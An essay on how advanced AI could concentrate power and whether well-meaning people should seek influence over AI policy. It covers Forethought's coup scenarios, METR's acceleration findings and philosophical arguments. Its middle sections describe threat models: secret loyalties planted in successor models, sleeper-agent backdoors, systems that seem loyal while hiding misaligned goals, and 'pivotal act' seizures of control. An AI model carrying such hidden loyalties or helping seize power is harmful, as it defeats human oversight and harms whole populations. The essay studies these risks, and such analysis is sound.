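# Power concentration from advanced AI and who should hold influence over policy

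## Why advanced AI could concentrate power

Power concentration from advanced AI is the possibility that a few people, by controlling AI systems that can do most human work, come to make the important decisions for everyone else without effective checks. "Advanced" AI ranges from systems that match human experts in most fields to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks. This possibility raises the factual question of whether and how AI could concentrate power, and the much older political question of who should hold power and on what terms.

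### What the words mean

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including outcomes that other people resist. Political theorists often distinguish power to do things from power over people. A laboratory that can design a vaccine has power to do something, and can use it without making anyone worse off. A landlord who can evict a tenant has power over that tenant. In politics, power to do things usually depends on power over people, because most large projects need other people's work and someone has to get them to do it. AI may weaken that dependence, because a person who can get a great deal done without help has less reason to bargain with anyone.

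A power-holder is a person or body whose decisions shape outcomes for others. Influence over policy is the ability to shape laws, government decisions or a company's rules, with or without formal office. A minister has it, and so does the adviser who drafts the minister's bill. People inside AI companies also have it if they write model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Those documents would matter much more if the system ran a tax office than they do when it helps with homework.

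Power is legitimate when its holder acquires and uses it through a process that the people subject to it have reason to accept. Legitimacy is distinct from how widely power is shared. For example, a parliament might lawfully give enormous powers to a single office, and a dozen warlords might share control of a country with no legitimacy.

*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that power is already unevenly distributed, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. But power is still more widely spread than it might be in the future. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. The concern is a much more extreme concentration, in which a handful of people decide what AI gets built, who benefits from it and what governments do.

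### The people who can refuse

The central argument starts from an observation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." A ruler needs soldiers, who can decline to fire on a crowd; officials, who can deliberately lose paperwork; and workers, who can stay at home. They seldom have to refuse, because a ruler who expects refusal will usually not give the order. Nobody designed this check, and it works even where the constitution is a sham.

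In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argued that AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove a check on power. Launching a coup, running Amazon and invading a country all take large numbers of willing people, and their willingness limits how outrageous the project can be. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Labour is also the one valuable thing that nearly everybody owns. A government can lock up a worker, but it cannot confiscate the worker's labour and use it.

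Hadshar also points out that a billionaire today cannot turn a fortune into arbitrary amounts of labour, because people have particular skills and dislikes, organisations stop working well beyond a certain size, and raising new humans takes decades. AI workers would have fewer such limits, since whoever has the computing power can make more copies. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, though this depends heavily on the assumption that each copy uses computation as efficiently as a human brain. But AI could concentrate power with far fewer than a billion copies if they could replace the particular people whose refusal would have mattered.

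Seizing power with AI also requires systems that reliably do what their controller intends. A system trained to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the old check on power. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and those its developers or users intended. If it is obvious, it probably protects against would-be rulers, since few people would stage a coup with an army that might turn on them. Forethought points out that hidden misalignment gives no such protection, because a plotter could use systems that only seemed loyal, win, and then lose everything to those systems.

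### How a small group could seize a state

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies for an AI-enabled coup is singular loyalty, in which an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that answer to one leader or a small group. This can happen openly and, at first, perhaps legally. Forethought does not think such loyalty is the default, and expects pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. Its scenarios depend on small omissions. In one, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a stand-off with a rival. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots follow some illegal orders. In another, an AI company trains its automated engineers to follow any lawful instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity.

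Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to advance one person's or group's interests. Such a system would pass its tests and work normally until the time came to act on that loyalty. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has already replaced most employees with obedient AI. That person could order the AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until one was used in military equipment. No other human would need to know. The idea has some experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. Those experiments don't show whether a hidden disposition could survive many generations of training, or whether competent outside auditors would miss it.

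The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Suppose AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and only a few executives or officials can use it. They could design new weapons without engineers who might alert the press, or hack into the autonomous weapons a state already has. They might not need many weapons, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes the loyalty problems worse, because a person with far better AI than the auditors have can hide things from them.

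These risks depend on AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote, and singular and secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once such systems are used in armies and ministries. The evidence consists largely of scenarios, while the historical record counts against them because coups in mature democracies almost never happen. How reassuring this is depends on why coups are so rare. If the reason is that plotters cannot find enough people to go along with them, AI would weaken that protection, and Forethought's recommended safeguards, such as audits for secret loyalties, are attempts to replace it.

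### Concentration without a coup

80,000 Hours treats power grabs as one of three routes to concentrated power, along with economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening, because a coup takes over one institution and no single institution makes all the important decisions today. Its definition of a power grab covers military coups, but also a group with a large enough advantage in AI labour that it could persuade others to cede power or build up a force in secret.

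Advanced AI could concentrate power economically by removing one of the reasons governments have to treat their citizens well. Besides moral and electoral reasons, governments have a self-interested one, because healthy, educated people pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Hadshar compares the result to the "resource curse" of oil-rich autocracies, whose rulers can rely on oil revenue and neglect the population. Income would also shift from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer.

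In a more extreme version, one company or country grows faster than the rest of the world for so long that its share of the world's resources approaches 100%. An actor that starts with 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%, takes about forty years to reach 99%. If it doubles every year, it takes about fourteen. Throughout that time, it has to keep its technology from spreading and keep governments from taxing or seizing it. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes it describes speculative, and that label seems to fit this one better than the loss of tax leverage, which requires only extensive automation.

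The least studied route is interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. This could be deliberate, such as AI-run lobbying tailored to each member of a legislature. It could also happen without a plot, because AI companies keep secrets for commercial reasons, events may move too fast to follow, and people who rely on AI advisers may get advice that slightly favours the firms that built them. When Qureshi raised the objection that people would distrust what an AI told them about powerful people, Hadshar replied that people believe plenty of what they read online because they have formed habits about which sources to trust. She added that there may be too much information to filter without AI. She worries more about mild bias, because people might give up systems that were flagrantly biased. She is also more concerned about journalists and judges, whose work is to check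 the powerful, than about the general public.

These processes could reinforce one another while elections continue. In Hadshar's illustration, American parties pick candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, candidates compete by offering better state handouts to people who no longer have jobs, and voters get richer and are fairly content. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, although the country has not abolished any institutions.

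Hadshar accepts that the strongest objection to this scenario is that almost nobody would want it to happen, including most people who are powerful now and would lose out to whoever came top. She answers that people can share an interest and still fail to act on it. They may not notice in time, since ordinary corruption and a permanent shift of power can look alike from outside, or they may be busy with a war or mass unemployment. Some of the current elite may be getting so rich that they don't mind. Courts and legislatures, which developed over centuries to work at human speed, may respond too slowly. Her answer depends mostly on how fast the change happens, because a democracy that has a fair chance of noticing a loss of control over its own affairs in twenty years may not notice it in two.

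### Why power might stay spread out

Technology has dispersed power before, as when the printing press helped move it from the church to city merchants. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI might not concentrate power. Capabilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. Urged on by voters and the press, governments may tax the gains from automation and restrain the use of large AI workforces. Fear of misalignment may slow deployment. Cheap access to good models could narrow the differences between people, and AI could make direct democracy easier by collecting the preferences of millions of people.

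Close competition between developers is probably the most familiar reason AI might not concentrate power. If several companies have equally good systems, no single company can dictate terms, and exclusive access is hard to keep. Forethought thinks a single dominant project would raise the danger considerably, but that executives or officials could still exploit their position even with several comparable companies. Competition between AI companies would also divide the gains among more owners without restoring workers' leverage.

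Competition itself depends on the strength of the feedback from automated AI research. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company with a better model improves its next model faster, and a small lead may grow into a large one. If the feedback is weak, companies that are behind catch up. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views that experts held early in 2026. Some saw the growing use of AI inside AI companies as the start of full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers have always used.

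### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence came that November from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

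METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

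*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the growth rate of model capabilities implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Model capabilities grow from more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while compute keeps adding the same amount, methods must supply three times what they did before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally and holds experiment compute fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.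 Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement is only suggestive, since self-reports are a poor measure of productivity and the equal weighting is an assumption.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sensible, but the public still learned about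 the change late, in outline, and on the company's terms. 80,000 Hours expects this kind of opacity to make concentration hard to resist.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the dramatic-acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

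Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, records "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with some components automated and humans still involved. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, by the end of November the laboratory was crediting Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, and AI agents controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models. Both accounts can be true if agents are doing a growing share of the work but the overall pace has not yet changed. A company also has some motive to understate acceleration in a safety report and overstate it when explaining a success.

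The gap between developers matters more for the distribution of power than their pace. If every leading company doubled its pace, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead did before, and the order of the companies would stay the same. If one company accelerates and the others do not, the gap keeps growing for as long as the difference in pace lasts. METR's findings make it much harder to argue that the feedback is negligible, but they do not establish whether it will compound, as Cotra thinks it could, or whether one developer could keep the benefit to itself.

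### The dispute

The possibility that advanced AI could concentrate power is serious enough that it matters who would hold that power, but people who agree on the danger draw opposite conclusions from it. Some hold that power will always exist, so people with ethical aims should seek it, along with influence over policy, before people with worse aims do. Others answer that good aims don't give anyone the right to rule, or that those aims fade once a person or group has what it wanted. They disagree about whether well-meaning people may seek power, whether such people stay well-meaning once they hold it, and how a society should share out influence over AI and the rules that govern it.

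## The case for well-meaning people seeking power

The simplest argument for seeking power is that somebody will have it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that seeking power is not bad, because power will always exist and it had better be "in the hands of good people with ethical goals". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and it has funded much of the work on AI safety. The commenter was replying to *An elephant in the community building room*, a post about how the movement should grow, which mentions a fear of seeming to seek power. The commenter thought appearances were irrelevant. Part of the movement does seek power, by any normal definition, since it wants to influence government policy on AI and the direction of AI companies.

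In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. Power over important decisions will exist whatever anyone does.
2. Somebody will hold it.
3. What happens to everyone else depends on the holder's aims.
4. Therefore people with ethical aims should seek it.

The first two premises are close to truisms, and anyone who accepts the third has most of what the conclusion requires. But the argument leaves out two further requirements, that the well-meaning person's attempt makes power more likely to end up in good hands and that it does no more harm along the way than it prevents.

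The commenter did not think good aims were enough either. They argued that if everyone who gains power comes from a privileged and homogeneous minority, blind spots, bias and self-interest are likely to affect how they use it, and the power may end up serving that minority even if nobody intends it to. History has so many examples of this that it would be naive to expect an exception.

The post contrasts "Global EA", which would spread the movement's ideas to anyone anywhere, with "Narrow EA", which would look for the few most influential or promising people and win them over. The author, who grew up in South Africa, had come to favor the narrow version with some sadness, partly because of cost. Bringing someone from South Africa or India to a conference in the United States or Britain costs roughly four times as much as a local person's travel. A movement that wants influence on a limited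 budget will therefore tend to recruit people who are already influential, which produces the homogeneous group that the commenter feared.

### Why staying out may not be innocent

The idea that good people should rule to keep worse people out goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. Socrates tells Glaucon that decent people will not take office for money or honour, so something has to compel them. In the translation that Lapham's Quarterly prints, the greatest punishment for refusing is "to be ruled by someone worse than oneself". People now quote the line to encourage voting, but the surrounding passage, which the classics site Sententiae Antiquae also translates, supports accepting power when the alternative is worse, not seeking it. Socrates says that people think it shameful to pursue office without compulsion, and that decent people accept it because they fear the penalty, not because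 they expect to enjoy the job.

*Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture by the sociologist Max Weber from the time of the German revolution, is more favorable to people who seek power. Weber contrasts two ways of acting morally. Someone with an "ethic of ultimate ends" does what is right and leaves the results to God. Someone with an "ethic of responsibility" answers for the foreseeable results, including those of doing nothing. On the second view, a politician who refuses to resist evil by force is responsible if evil wins. Weber therefore considers striving for power an unavoidable means of politics, and an instinct for it normal in a politician. He objects when the striving stops serving a cause and becomes "personal self-intoxication".

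Weber still thought politics was dangerous for good people. He argued that a responsible politician has to plan for people's ordinary failings and has no right to assume they are good, and that no ethical theory can settle when a good end justifies a dangerous means. His example is a group of revolutionary socialists who, during the First World War, preferred several more years of war followed by a revolution to immediate peace without one. Weber thought any trained socialist knew that the revolution would produce another bourgeois economy, without the feudal remnants. Anyone who took responsibility for results would have had to weigh that outcome against the extra years of killing.

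*Political Action* (Walzer 1973) examines what becomes of a good person who accepts Weber's terms. Michael Walzer's essay made "dirty hands" a standard topic in political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* summarizes the idea as the claim that correct political action must sometimes conflict with profound moral norms. Walzer imagines a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. In a second case, a new leader who came to office promising to end a colonial war learns that a captured rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. The leader orders the rebel tortured, despite having always believed that torture is wrong.

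Walzer thinks that both may be doing the right thing and that both are guilty of a wrong. He also thinks that voters who care about the election should want this candidate in particular to make the deal, because this candidate has scruples about it. Such scruples are a better reason to prefer well-meaning power-holders than nicer goals alone, because a person who breaks a rule and still believes in it will presumably be slower to break it again.

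But Walzer disagrees with Weber about who should judge such a person. Weber's tragic hero settles the matter with his own conscience. Walzer objects that this lets a leader who lies and sends people to their deaths decide how much he should suffer for it, and that the leader may be a hypocrite. Walzer wants society to set the penalty. He also says that people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, so even if good people are allowed to seek power, it does not follow that they must.

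### If someone worse would take the place

The replacement argument applies Plato's point to particular jobs. The usual example comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist with small children, needs work, and an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will push the research harder. Williams thought that George's convictions still gave him a strong reason to refuse.

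MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends the other answer for many cases. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker's contribution is one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes the climate worse only to the extent that they do more damage than another engineer would have done. His best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the proceeds to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than anyone else would have. MacAskill was writing about people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away, and he excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. Still, Schindler's case applies quite well to power, because a large part of the good he did came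 from holding a post and deliberately doing the job badly.

How much good a newcomer does by taking a post depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose the newcomer would do good worth *a*, a replacement would do good worth *b*, and the chance that anyone else would fill the post is *q*. If an empty post counts as zero, the newcomer makes a difference of *a* − *qb*. For MacAskill's charity worker, *a* = 10, *b* = 9 and *q* = 1, so the difference is 1. Now suppose the post is harmful, and the newcomer would do 8 units of harm and the replacement 10. If someone else is certain to take the job, the newcomer prevents 2 units of harm. If the chance is only 50%, refusing would lead to 5 units of harm on average, so accepting adds 3. Accepting reduces expected harm only if the chance is above 80%, so someone who plans to do a harmful job a bit more gently has to be quite sure that it would not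 otherwise go unfilled.

People can seldom be that sure. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) partly retreats from the argument, which had been central to the organisation's early advice. It includes an apology for having presented the argument too simply, sometimes as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. Skilled posts often stay empty because the employer can't find a suitable second choice, and the best applicant may be much better at the job than the next, and so do more harm if the job is harmful. Most moral theories that are not purely about consequences also forbid harming a person even if somebody else was about to do so, as in shooting a man just before a hitman does.

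The displaced person will also go on to do something else. Benjamin Todd's 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, replaces the simple comparison between two people with a chain, in which each person who loses a place takes another and displaces someone else. A would-be regulator with bad aims who loses the post to a better candidate may end up lobbying the regulator. A new hire may also displace nobody. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires as many qualified people as it can find, so a new recruit makes the firm bigger without taking anyone's place.

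The replacement argument works best for offices that are fixed in number and always filled, such as a seat in parliament or the headship of a regulator. It is weaker for a job at a fast-growing company, and it hardly works for someone who founds a company, because there was no existing post for a worse person to take. Ngo (2024) writes in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that AI safety advocates were involved in founding three leading AI laboratories. Each laboratory added a competitor, whatever else it achieved. A founder could still argue that a careful company changes how its rivals behave, but that claim needs its own evidence.

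### Joining a company one thinks dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher and worked for almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a decision of this kind in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he would help write the model spec for Claude, even though he saw a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's entire future. He believed that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

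Carlsmith's reasons for taking the job were mostly about the work. He thought the content of a model spec could matter in many high-stakes ways, including for misuse by people who seek power, and that his background suited him to the task. He also expected to learn a lot about how frontier AI development works after years of writing about it from a distance. None of these reasons depends on keeping a worse person out of the job. He applies the replacement argument to the company, holding that the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway. He adds in a footnote that there are bad versions of this justification, such as wanting to be part of the action.

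Carlsmith discusses the objections at length. One is that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race and eventually deploying dangerous systems. He thinks it probably does more good, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI landscape without it. He acknowledges that this thought experiment has a weakness, since Anthropic's staff would have been doing something else. He also thinks it can be right to work at a harmful institution if one's own work counteracts the harm, although a new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing.

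Another objection is that safety-minded people should work on "capability restraint", meaning ways to slow or halt frontier development, and that they can do this better from outside AI companies. Carlsmith answers that restraint gives people more time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that people inside a company can also help with restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and advocates who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI), and he accepts that he is making this concentration worse.

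The remaining objections concern how the job might affect him and other people's trust. Under the terms he negotiated, Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected informal pressure. He planned to keep in touch with people who see AI differently and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or handle a fall in the value of his shares, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. Because joining might look like an endorsement, he listed his disagreements with the company.

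Greg Colbourn replied on the forum that the post read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. That is a little unfair, because a person can think an industry should not exist in its present form and still be right to take a job in it. A better criticism came from an automated review that another reader, David Reinstein, posted below the essay. According to the review, Carlsmith had not explored how rationalisation might lead one safety-minded researcher after another to the same conclusion. Each decision could look reasonable alone, but together they could give a company excellent staff who believe nobody would let it do this work in a wiser world.

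Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Michael Dickens asked him under what conditions it should drop out, which matters because a company's willingness to leave restrains it only if someone can tell when it should.

### Whether this much power is unavoidable

There will always be power, but there need not always be a position from which one company or one official can decide everyone else's future. Every country has police, for example, but many have no secret police. The argument for well-meaning people seeking power is plausible because some power will always exist, but in AI people often apply it to an amount of power that nobody has yet held and that somebody would first have to build.

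Carlsmith does not treat that power as inevitable. He writes that there is a clear solution in principle, which is coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence until people know far more about how to do it safely. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should stop on its own, because some competitors say they will go ahead regardless, so Anthropic stopping would not make them stop. This is a fair point about a single company, but it doesn't show that governments could not stop all of them. The companies' own participation also helps make the race look unstoppable to everyone else in it.

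On the other hand, somebody has to enforce restraint. Carlsmith notes that restraint could make extreme concentrations of power more likely, since a body that can stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence is itself very powerful. So a modest version of the first premise still holds, which is that some people will have considerable power over AI on any path. How much they will have, and what others can do about it, is still open.

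### How much the holder's aims decide

The third premise is weaker than it looks, and Weber offers one of the best arguments against it. He thought that the final result of political action regularly has a paradoxical relation to the original intention. A leader who wants to establish justice by force needs followers, whom Weber calls a "machine", and has to keep rewarding them with victory, revenge, loot and jobs. The leader's achievements therefore depend more on the followers' motives than on the leader's own. The head of a company has a milder version of this problem with investors and staff. Carlsmith is wary of any hopeful story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

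Ability matters as well as aims. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote his post, expects that as AI becomes more capable and its dangers less speculative, more decision-makers will come to worry about it without prompting. If so, it matters less whether the person in charge already worries about AI risk, and more whether they are broadly competent and can respond sensibly to confusing, stressful events. Someone who sincerely worries about AI risk but panics could do worse than a calm sceptic. Power may also change the aims of whoever holds it, which would make their original aims a poor guide.

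Advanced AI could make the third premise truer than it was in Weber's day, because a leader served by obedient AI has no human followers to reward. The leader's aims would then matter more, and if they turned out to be bad, nobody would be left to refuse to carry them out.

### Whether outsiders can tell

Almost everyone who seeks power claims to have good aims, and many believe it. When Weber was asked, in effect, to admire the revolutionaries of his day for their noble intentions, he replied that their adversaries claimed equally lofty ones "in complete subjective sincerity". If the rule is that people with ethical aims should seek power, those who follow it will be the people who *think* their aims are ethical, which is nearly everybody. The forum commenter wrote of good people with ethical goals, then in the next sentence of "people who share my political ideals", without noting the change.

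Ngo argues that outsiders have very little evidence by which to judge the AI safety community's motives. He calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever the motive. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems and recruits students. He doesn't accuse its members of being selfish, and accepts that getting anything done takes some power. But a selfish group would do many of the same things, and people often invent good arguments afterwards for what they wanted to do anyway. It is therefore fairly sensible for outsiders to ignore the arguments and look at who ends up with more power. The resulting backlash is a drawback of seeking power, even for sincere people.

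Ngo suggested that the community put more effort into legitimacy and the general competence of decision-makers. One reader replied that neither would help much, and that safety goals would need something much closer to having "our" people in power, people with a rare combination of properties. But the reader also wanted any gain in power to come with limits on its use, and was suspicious of seeking power without them. A group gives no grounds for confidence if it says it has no idea how it will need to use its power, but that the right people will know when the time comes. Ngo answered that people who expect catastrophe tend to overrate strategies that involve seeking power. The need for "our" people might be real, but by asking for limits, the reader concedes that outsiders should not have to take it on trust.

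Outsiders can check commitments more easily than motives. MacAskill worried that colleagues would corrupt well-paid altruists, so he suggested that the altruists announce their plans widely, which would make backing out embarrassing, or sign a deed that legally binds them to give. The equivalent for someone in power would be a fixed term, published rules or a body able to dismiss them. People with bad aims can accept these limits too, but their aims then matter less because the limits constrain what they can do.

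### Open office, hidden influence and seizure

The argument best supports seeking power by accepted means, such as standing for election, applying for a post in a ministry or lobbying under one's own name. The office exists anyway, and somebody else would fill it. Rivals can challenge a candidate's claims, and voters or superiors can remove an officeholder who turns out badly. It also doesn't matter that everyone thinks their own aims are the good ones, since the candidates in an ordinary election all think so too. Carlsmith took his job openly and explained his reasons at length, so his own conduct fits this description. His openness can't settle whether Anthropic's power is legitimate.

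Hidden influence is harder to defend. Suppose a group places sympathetic people in government offices and conceals that it chose and paid them. The premises about power are as true as before, but nobody outside the group can check whether the power has gone to better people, and a group with worse aims could use the same secrecy. Walzer's candidate is an awkward case, because his deal with the ward boss is surely secret, and some supporters back him because they believe he would never make one. But he still has to face the voters, and Walzer wants such wrongdoing to be punished, which can't happen if the deal is never discovered. His essay might excuse an occasional concealed bargain, but it is poor support for a strategy built on concealment.

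Justifying a seizure of control requires the most extreme form of the first premise. Some people who worry about AI have discussed a "pivotal act", a drastic step that whoever first has sufficiently powerful AI would take to stop anyone else from building a dangerous version. A contributor to the forum discussion *Longtermists are perceived as power-seeking* thought this sounded like an attempt to take temporary control of the future without worrying much about consent. The plan's defenders expect the AI to eventually carry out what humanity collectively wants. The contributor recalled that Lenin expected the state to wither away once the dictatorship of the proletariat had built up industry.

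The argument justifies seizing power only if somebody else is about to seize it, that person would be worse, and the only way to stop them is to do it first. If an alliance of governments or safeguards in the AI systems could prevent the seizure, the concentration of power is avoidable and the argument fails at its first step. Someone who believes all three conditions hold may be wrong about any of them, and will be judging under pressure while rivals can apply the same reasoning to them. Voters can remove an elected official who turns out to be wrong, but after a successful seizure nobody else can correct the mistake.

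## The case for leaving control with a few

Some people accept that nobody could correct a ruler who commanded superintelligence, but still think control by one person or a small group may be the least bad outcome. They compare it with futures in which rival developers cut corners to beat one another, or in which thousands of people each have an AI that would design a plague if told to.

### Fewer projects or fewer people

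80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it also describes possible benefits. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. The risk of a great-power war would disappear if one country held all the power. If only one organisation had AI that could help make biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. A government might also find it easier to enforce safety rules in one place. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* as a deliberately one-sided account of the dangers of centralised AI development, but he conceded that a single project might be the best available option, because many developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

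It is unclear how much racing a single project would prevent. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one Western effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work) with several. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside the merged project might still race, and regulation could slow the companies down without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

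A single project's effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when AI becomes dangerous without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically awkward to pause. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, was that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought did not think checks written into the project's design would be a good substitute for competitors, because whoever ran the project could later remove those checks.

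80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the sole power could itself be dangerous, because a prize that large would tempt people to take desperate risks.

All these arguments support having few separately controlled AI systems, but they have little bearing on how many people should control each one. A parliament or a group of countries could direct a single project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an international body with a monopoly on development, designed partly to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The case for a single ruler, or a very small group of rulers, needs a further argument about how such people would behave.

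### A debate by private revision

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made that argument in August 2026 in a debate with a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it. They published it on LessWrong, a forum that much of the AI safety community uses. To disagree more productively than they had in comment sections, each wrote a statement, sent it privately to the other, and revised it to withstand the other's. After about ten rounds over roughly a month, they still disagreed but were both content to publish. Herd's side grew too long for the format, so he also published it at length as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

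Both writers assumed that developers would manage to build obedient AI, and they argued about whether it should obey a few people or many. Both would rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that it acted on good values of its own. Looking back, Herd thought that they had mostly been making separate points, with cousin_it warning against putting an elite in charge and Herd warning against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. They still disagreed about how dangerous a single ruler would be.

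### Why Herd expects secure rulers to behave well

Herd calls a person "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill. He thinks nearly everyone meets this standard, including most people with psychopathic traits, and that the powerful are only modestly worse than average. Most of them are kind to their children and pets. If such a person could make everybody rich by giving one instruction to an AI, even slight goodwill would be enough for them to do it.

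Herd then has to explain why rulers with fairly ordinary temperaments have treated people so horribly. He argues that they were never safe. Most monarchs who lost power risked death, and torture for themselves and their families, and fighting to keep power made them worse. They were also badly informed. He thinks that under dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. He cites a Soviet regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and who had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

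Herd attributes much of the rest to greed. He says Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly because they wanted more wealth, although they could have treated them better and given up relatively little comfort. Some of the worst abuses seem to have come when a noble faced financial ruin. Herd discloses that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, which leaves his main historical example without much support.

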